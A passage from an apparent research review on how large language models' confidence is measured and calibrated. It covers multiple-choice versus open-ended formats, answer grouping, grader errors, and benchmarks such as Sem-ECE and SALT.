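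Some replies contain no usable number. With one version of the question prompt, software could read a confidence from fewer than 5% of Mistral 7B's replies on three of the five tests. With other versions, the share of readable replies ranged from 29% to 100%. The request for confidence was the same in every version, so the wording of the original question affected a later reply.

Researchers normally drop replies they can't read, which changes which questions are averaged. In Kim and Kang's work, only 26% of Llama 3 8B's replies passed the format check when the prompt asked for a number from 0 to 100. If nearly all of a model's multiple-choice replies are readable but only some of its open-ended ones are, part of any difference in calibration between the formats may come from which questions remain.

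### Removing the options in seven languages

Terranova and colleagues compared token scores and stated confidence in English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese. To convert verbal hedges into numbers, they had native speakers judge how likely each hedged answer sounded. The ratings varied by language. For example, Japanese speakers rated the most confident phrases lower than speakers of the other languages did.

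On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that models assigned to the answer letters were the best calibrated of four confidence measures, across 23 model variants from five families. Agreement among ten sampled answers came second, hedging words third, and percentages stated by the model last. Calibration was better in English than in every other language tested, although the difference from French was not statistically clear. Lower accuracy in the other languages explained only part of the gap.

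They then removed the options and tested five instruction-tuned models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on 500 questions per language.

| Without options | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.537 | 0.489 | 0.554 | 27.7% |
| Verbal hedge | 0.490 | 0.405 | 0.564 | 25.1% |

Terranova and colleagues conclude that hedges work better than token probabilities in this format. The hedges have lower calibration error, but neither score separates right answers from wrong ones much better than chance, and their AUROC values are nearly the same. If both scores were overconfident throughout, average confidence was about 0.74 for the hedges and about 0.81 for the token probabilities. The hedges may therefore have lower calibration error mostly because they map to lower numbers.

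The token score's AUROC of 0.554 is close to the 0.568 that Kim and Kang got after a bare question. Their work suggests that another prompt could give quite a different result, so the change in ranking between the two formats is weak evidence about the effect of offering answer options. Terranova and colleagues also used a different token score in each format, the probability of a single letter for multiple-choice questions and an average over the whole answer for open-ended ones.

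The Terranova and Sanz-Guerrero teams both found that instruction tuning worsens the calibration of letter probabilities, but their results on stated confidence conflict. Terranova and colleagues found that tuning improved its calibration, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the average ECE of stated percentages rose from 0.39 in base models to 0.61 in tuned models with the template.

Differences in measurement could explain this. Terranova and colleagues had each model write an answer and its confidence in a set format, which base models often fail to follow. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues supplied the answers and picked the most likely reply from a fixed list, so ignoring instructions couldn't hurt a base model's results.

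### Is confidence a stable property?

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that stated confidence "cannot be treated as a stable scalar property of the model." The evidence supports this for the numbers that small models state. Whether the conclusion extends to token scores depends on if one means their level or their rank order.

Kim and Kang scored the same answers in six prompts that all included the short-guess instruction. The average token score ranged from 0.56 to 0.73, but AUROC stayed between 0.71 and 0.76. With that instruction included, changing the prompt shifted the average score but had less effect on how well the scores ranked correct answers above incorrect ones.

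In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with 11 models and four open-ended question sets. They worded the instruction in ten ways, and when the answer kept its meaning, the token score typically varied by only about 0.05. This is consistent with Kim and Kang's large shift because they asked the model to be concise in every version. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the token score had an average AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.80 for P(True) and 0.66 for stated confidence.

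However, a score can be steady because it doesn't depend on the answer. Xia and colleagues included a probe that reads the model's activations at the end of the question, before any answer exists. It gives every answer to a question the same score, yet it had an AUROC of 0.82 on PopQA. It was probably detecting which questions were hard. That is useful for deciding when to search for evidence, but it can't help choose between two answers to the same question. Stated confidence also changed very little when the answer's meaning changed.

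Ghosh and colleagues' data also contain a signal that ranks answers well. They split the Brier score into a calibration term, a term for how well the score sorts answers (called resolution), and a term that depends only on overall accuracy $a$:

$$\mathrm{BS}\approx\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr)^2-\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-a\bigr)^2+a(1-a).$$

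On 842 questions, recalibrated stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.033, compared with 0.068 for agreement among ten samples. But sample agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better, lower Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Stated confidence had the lower ECE because it stayed close to the models' average accuracy of 28%. Anyone comparing formats by ECE alone could easily prefer the less useful signal.

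### What a format comparison must hold fixed

Most of this evidence comes from open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and Kim and Kang did not test models that reason before they answer. The effects may be smaller in the strongest current models. Until someone measures them there, a comparison of multiple-choice and open-ended confidence should keep the following the same in both formats:

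- **The model.** Both formats need the same version, with the same tuning and chat template.
- **The instruction to be brief.** If one prompt asks for only a letter, the other should ask for only a short answer.
- **The place where the token score is read.** The natural choice is the prompt that produced the answer. If one prompt also asks for confidence, so should the other.
- **The text that is scored.** This should be the model's own answer. When Kim and Kang scored the reference answer instead, AUROC in the original prompt rose from 0.757 to 0.783, because the score then contained information from the answer key.
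- **The request for confidence.** The scale, the wording and the turn that holds the answer all affect the result.
- **The questions that count.** A question should stay in the comparison only if the replies are readable in both formats.

The researcher should report AUROC as well as ECE, and state how they convert token probabilities into a confidence score. The conversion can't be the same for a multiple-choice letter and a written answer.

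P(True) and stated confidence avoid this difficulty because the model can rate any answer in a separate prompt. A researcher could ask a question with and without answer options, replace the letter in the multiple-choice answer with the text of that option, and have the model rate both answers with and without the list of options. Comparing the four ratings would show whether the list affects confidence by changing which answer the model gives or how it judges an answer.

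## Grouping and grading open-ended answers

Two multiple-choice answers are the same if they choose the same letter, and an answer is right if its letter matches the answer key. Open-ended answers require judgment about which ones mean the same thing and which are right. Researchers usually leave both decisions to software, whose mistakes can make a model look better or worse calibrated than it is.

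### Ten answers to one question

Suppose a researcher asks a model for the capital of Australia ten times. Four answers are just "Canberra", and three more add different details, such as a founding date. Two are "Sydney, not Canberra", and one is "Melbourne". Seven answers belong in the Canberra group, so the model's confidence in Canberra is 0.7. Leaving out the three detailed answers would lower this to 0.4, while including the two Sydney answers because they mention Canberra would raise it to 0.9.

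| Grouping | Share of largest group | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| Each longer Canberra answer gets its own group | 0.4 | 1.61 |
| "Sydney, not Canberra" joins the Canberra group | 0.9 | 0.33 |

Splitting a group lowers confidence, and merging two groups raises it. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes a real case of splitting with this same question. Several samples named Canberra and added invented history or statistics. The usual test for shared meaning requires each answer to imply the other, and "Canberra" doesn't imply the extra claims. Entropy was close to its maximum, although nearly all the samples named the same city. The project then switched to extracting a short answer from each response before grouping.

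Grading errors change the measured accuracy, which ECE compares with the model's confidence. Suppose the model has a confidence of 0.7 on each of ten questions and gets seven right, so its ECE is zero. If the grader marks one of the right answers wrong, measured accuracy falls to 60% and ECE rises to 0.1. Grading errors can also hide miscalibration. If the model's confidence were instead 0.9 on every question, the true ECE would be 0.2, but a grader that accepted two of the wrong answers would produce a measured ECE of zero.

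### How often grouping fails

Grouping seems to work fairly well on short factual questions. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) audits the grouping for 100 questions with ten answers each. A small model grouped the answers, as in the original version of semantic entropy. Claude 4.5 checked the groups, and a person reviewed its checks. The grouping was 94% accurate, and most errors split up refusals that differed only in wording.

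Splitting refusals into separate groups by mistake may do little harm. Ten refusals in a single group would have an entropy of zero, as if the model were certain of an answer. Splitting them gives a high entropy, which better reflects the model's uncertainty.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites what appears to be the same audit as evidence that large language models group short answers reliably. But in that audit, the small model did the grouping and the large one only checked it.

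The standard method of grouping answers works badly on computer code. In *Functional Entropy* (2026), it put all the sampled programs into one group for more than 80% of the Python and SQL prompts. Semantic entropy therefore hardly varied, and it separated working programs from faulty ones little better than chance. Grouping programs by whether they behave the same way worked better.

*Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, points out that answers can be grouped in several valid ways, depending on the level of abstraction. Ibuprofen and naproxen, for example, are different drugs of the same class. If a model recommends each of them five times out of ten, its confidence is 0.5 when answers are grouped by drug and 1.0 when they are grouped by class. In a multiple-choice test, the test writer chooses the level of detail when writing the options.

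### How the grader changes the results

Software usually grades a written answer by comparing it with a reference answer, either counting the words they share or asking a language model whether they match. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. Of these, 61 used automatic grading, and only 14 of those checked the grader against human judgment.

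Ilia and Aziz then graded answers from four small open models by hand and compared seven uncertainty scores under human and automatic grading. The table shows the AUROC of the best and worst of the seven scores for Llama 3.1 8B on unambiguous questions from AmbigQA. It groups the automatic graders by how well they matched the human grades.

| Grader | Stated confidence | Entropy over answer strings |
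|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Good automatic graders | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Medium | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Poor | 0.47 | 0.83 |

Under the poor graders, the best score looked worse than chance and the worst one looked excellent.

Ilia and Aziz conclude that grading errors do the most damage to the most informative scores. Random errors alone would produce some of that pattern. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, show that if a grader flips each grade with probability $p$, and half the answers are right, then

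$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}}=(1-2p)\,\mathrm{AUROC}+p.$$

Flipping one grade in ten lowers an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.84, but lowers one of 0.60 only to 0.58. Luck probably contributes too. Ilia and Aziz picked the best of seven scores on just 100 answers per model and question type, so the chosen score's initial AUROC was likely a little too high.

However, grading errors can raise an AUROC from 0.58 to 0.83 only if they are related to the uncertainty score rather than random. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) identifies answer length as the most serious case. A grader that counts shared words tends to reject a long answer when the reference is only a word or two, and longer answers also tend to have higher entropy. The score then seems to predict errors because both the score and the grade depend on length.

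A researcher could make an uncertainty score look better by choosing a favorable grader. Ielanskyi and colleagues counted how often each score ranked in the top three. The probability of the least likely token ranked there 12.5% of the time when they averaged over several language-model graders, but 50% of the time with its most favorable grader. Answer length, which isn't meant to measure uncertainty, rose from 31% to 56%.

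Language models generally grade answers better than word counts do, but their grades depend on the model and the prompt. With a single grader, the standard deviation of an AUROC estimate could reach 0.04, as large as many of the differences between methods. Averaging over four graders roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than ten reduced it only slightly further.

Some reference answers are wrong, which no grader can fix. Ielanskyi and colleagues found obvious faults in most of the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their graders disagreed most. One reference answer was "(Wild) at", presumably meant to be "wild cat". The accepted answers to a question about which Canadian-born actor played an Irishman in *The Eagle Has Landed* included "County of Sutherland", a place in Scotland.

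Such problems are one reason researchers keep using multiple choice. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose it for *Beyond the Final Layer*, a study of calibration in more than 100 languages, because its labels are unambiguous. Llama 3's average ECE on multiple-choice questions was 4.6% in English and 23.1% in other languages. For written answers, the averages were 17.6% and 35.4%.

In the written test, an answer counted as correct only if it contained the reference answer. This could mark correct answers wrong in languages where names change their endings or have several spellings, so grading might explain part of the gap between languages. It can't explain the gap in the multiple-choice test, which suggests that much of the difference is real.

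### Choosing and scoring an answer on the same samples

Even perfect grouping leaves a statistical problem. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, address it with a method called Sem-ECE, which has four steps:

1. Sample up to 50 answers to each question.
2. Have a language model, GPT-5.4, group the answers by meaning.
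3. Take the largest group as the model's answer, and its share of the samples as the confidence.
4. Grade the answers and compute ECE.

The third step makes confidence too high. Suppose a model gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5. Ten samples split five to five only about a quarter of the time. Otherwise one answer leads by luck, and its lucky share becomes the model's confidence. On average the larger share is 0.62 with ten samples and 0.56 with fifty, although neither answer has a probability above 0.5. In general, if $\pi_k$ is the true probability of answer $k$ and $\hat\pi_k$ its share of the samples,

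$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_k\hat\pi_k\Bigr]\;\ge\;\max_k\pi_k.$$

Economists know this as the winner's curse: the winning bid at an auction tends to come from whoever overestimated the value most.

The held-out version of Sem-ECE uses half the samples to choose the answer and the other half to measure its share. Luck in the first half doesn't carry over to the second, so the average confidence in the example is 0.5, the correct value.

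The held-out version can instead underestimate the probability of the model's most likely answer when the first half of the samples picks a different one. If the two answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and each half has 25 samples, the first half picks the less likely answer about 15% of the time. Average confidence is therefore 0.57, slightly below 0.6. The estimate is still correct on average for whichever answer the first half picked.

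### Five commercial models

Wang and colleagues tested five commercial models on SimpleQA, PopQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions in many subjects. Each cell below gives accuracy, then the ECE of stated confidence, then the ECE of held-out agreement.

| Model | SimpleQA | HLE | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.336 / 0.515 / 0.179 | 0.101 / 0.680 / 0.452 | 0.399 / 0.376 / 0.261 |
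| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.482 / 0.203 / 0.345 | 0.205 / 0.456 / 0.440 | 0.505 / 0.277 / 0.389 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.609 / 0.377 / 0.172 | 0.151 / 0.792 / 0.523 | 0.508 / 0.459 / 0.307 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.229 / 0.606 / 0.349 | 0.069 / 0.732 / 0.584 | 0.409 / 0.431 / 0.302 |
| Mistral Large | 0.260 / 0.602 / 0.512 | 0.053 / 0.814 / 0.675 | 0.389 / 0.472 / 0.474 |

Held-out agreement had a lower ECE than stated confidence in 12 of the 15 cases, but it was also poorly calibrated, with an ECE of at least 0.17 in every case. On HLE, models that were right at most a fifth of the time often gave the same wrong answer repeatedly.

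Separating the samples made little difference. The held-out ECE was lower than the same-sample ECE in all 15 cases, but only by 0.006 to 0.020. A lower ECE also does not prove that the held-out version is more accurate, since any cut in confidence improves an overconfident model's ECE. Wang and colleagues show that when the top two answers are moderately close, the held-out ECE is lower but further from the value that unlimited samples would give.

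Grouping errors may also have made agreement look better calibrated than it was. If GPT-5.4 wrongly split some groups, it lowered the measured confidence of overconfident models. Stated confidence may have looked worse calibrated than it was, because Wang and colleagues counted any reply without a readable percentage as 100% confident.

Claude is an exception. On SimpleQA, its same-sample agreement averaged 0.835, while its accuracy was 0.482. The 0.353 difference equals its same-sample ECE, so agreement must have exceeded accuracy at practically every confidence level. Claude's average stated confidence can't have been above 0.685, the sum of its accuracy and the ECE of its stated confidence. Claude therefore expressed more doubt than its repeated answers suggested, and some of that doubt was justified.

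Agreement was more misleading than stated confidence in such cases. Wang and colleagues say that stated confidence was closer to accuracy only by chance, and that agreement gives an external reference for detecting miscalibration. But the grades already show that stated confidence is too high, without any measure of agreement.

### Long scientific answers

In a small human check, *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found automatic graders adequate for short answers, but correctness was much harder to establish for long ones.

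Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, avoid this problem by combining the two formats. Their benchmark has 685,000 responses from up to 20 models on seven sets of science and mathematics questions. Average response length ranges from 286 tokens on simple word problems to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Four of the seven sets are multiple choice. The model sees one option at a time and reasons at length about whether it is correct. A follow-up prompt then reduces the reasoning to a yes or a no, which is graded against the answer key. Although the responses are free text, they fall into only two possible groups and need no judge. The other three sets ask for a number, which a follow-up prompt extracts.

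Of the four scores they tested on these long responses, only agreement among ten samples was well calibrated:

- **Stated confidence** was nearly always high and showed no relation to accuracy in instruction-tuned models. Some reasoning models, notably OpenAI's gpt-oss family, did a little better.
- **P(True)** was close to 1 for most responses, right or wrong.
- **Claim-conditioned probability** asks, at each token, whether the likely alternatives would have changed the meaning, and multiplies the results. Like any product over tokens, it nearly vanishes in responses this long.
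- **Agreement** rose with accuracy on both the multiple-choice and the arithmetic questions.

A separate experiment used lettered multiple-choice questions and took the probability of the letter as the score. Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one option, so their scores were almost the same for every question. Results for reasoning models differed by developer. The reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 covered several options, and their letter probabilities were about as well calibrated as those of base models, or better. The gpt-oss and Magistral models settled on one option early, and their scores had the same problem as those of the instruction-tuned models.

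The good result for agreement seems to conflict with *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, which found that step-by-step reasoning disrupts this kind of calibration, even in base models. That paper also offers a theory of why agreement should be calibrated. Suppose a base model gives one group of answers a probability of 70% on questions where that group is right only 60% of the time. Moving some probability away from the group would improve the model's predictions of its training text, so training should remove the gap. But the model can make this correction only if it can predict, before it starts writing, which group its answer will likely fall in. This is feasible when the question asks for a capital city, but much harder when the answer depends on a page of reasoning.

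Differences in the task may explain part of the conflict. In Müller and colleagues' multiple-choice sets, the model judges a proposed answer instead of producing one. With one right option in four, a model that rejected everything would be right 75% of the time. That baseline doesn't apply to the arithmetic sets, where the model has to produce the number itself.

Müller and colleagues summarize each score by the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, but a high correlation does not establish that confidence is close to accuracy. A score that was 0.3 too high in every bin would have a perfect correlation and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.3. The paper's calibration plots do show confidence close to accuracy.

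They also say that agreement fails when a model repeats the same error, but report no sign of a systematic problem on their questions. The five commercial models made many such errors on SimpleQA and HLE. Good calibration on structured science questions is therefore weak evidence that agreement will be calibrated on obscure facts.

### Tasks with one exact answer

A program can also generate tasks along with their complete answers. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) does this in a benchmark called SALT. Its tasks include multiplying matrices, predicting the output of a piece of code, working out every fact that follows from a set of logical formulas, and replacing each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner. Each task has one long correct answer, and software compares each piece of the model's answer, such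 as a matrix entry, with the piece in the same position in the correct answer. This removes the need to group answers or rely on a judge that could make mistakes. The program can always generate new tasks that models can't have memorized.

More precise grading makes the measured AUROC more accurate. According to Amit and colleagues' formulas, 50 random errors in 1,000 grades would lower an AUROC of 0.80 to about 0.77, and 50 errors in the worst possible places could shift it by 0.10.

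In tests of more than 50 models, token scores beat stated confidence in both calibration and discrimination. SALT scores one short piece at a time instead of multiplying probabilities over thousands of tokens, which helps explain the contrast with the scientific benchmark. Token scores were better at identifying wrong lines than wrong individual entries. When entries were compared only within a single response, many models had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7, so a user could seldom rely on the scores to find the faulty entry.

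Reasoning made models more accurate and lowered their ECE, but it also lowered their AUROC. Amit and colleagues found that higher accuracy explained the whole improvement in ECE. Much the same seems to have happened when GPT-4o got a list of options on SimpleQA.

The tasks that allow exact grading are unlike most questions people ask. Each question is unambiguous and has one right answer that can be written only one way, and most require little knowledge of the world. The DNA task has a simple fixed rule, yet models got only 37.8% of it right on average. Those errors are slips in a long, repetitive task rather than gaps in knowledge, such as not knowing who won a prize.

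Exact grading also requires each piece of an answer to be in the right position. If a model skips one DNA letter, every later letter moves up a place, and most are marked wrong even if the model replaced them correctly. The skip is no reason for the model's confidence in those letters to fall, which could partly explain why scores for individual pieces discriminate so poorly. Amit and colleagues found that accuracy rose when they allowed for such shifts, but they kept the strict rule because a correct number in the wrong place in a matrix is still an error. That is a good argument for matrices, but it is weaker for tasks such as listing the animals mentioned in a passage.

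In the SALT paper's comparison with other tests, models ranked by accuracy in much the same order on SALT as on MMLU-Pro, with a correlation of 0.84. But the confidence scores that worked best often differed between the two. Agreement on confidence scores was better with AIME, a mathematics competition, where the rank correlation reached 0.68 for AUROC and 0.74 for ECE. SALT therefore seems reasonable for choosing a confidence score for long calculations, but not for factual questions.

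Programs can also grade answers to tasks that have many right answers. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend coding problems, which a program can grade by running tests, and writing tasks with fixed constraints. On the writing tasks, most of their language-model graders ranked the uncertainty scores differently than the exact check did, because a text could meet every constraint and look nothing like the reference answer.
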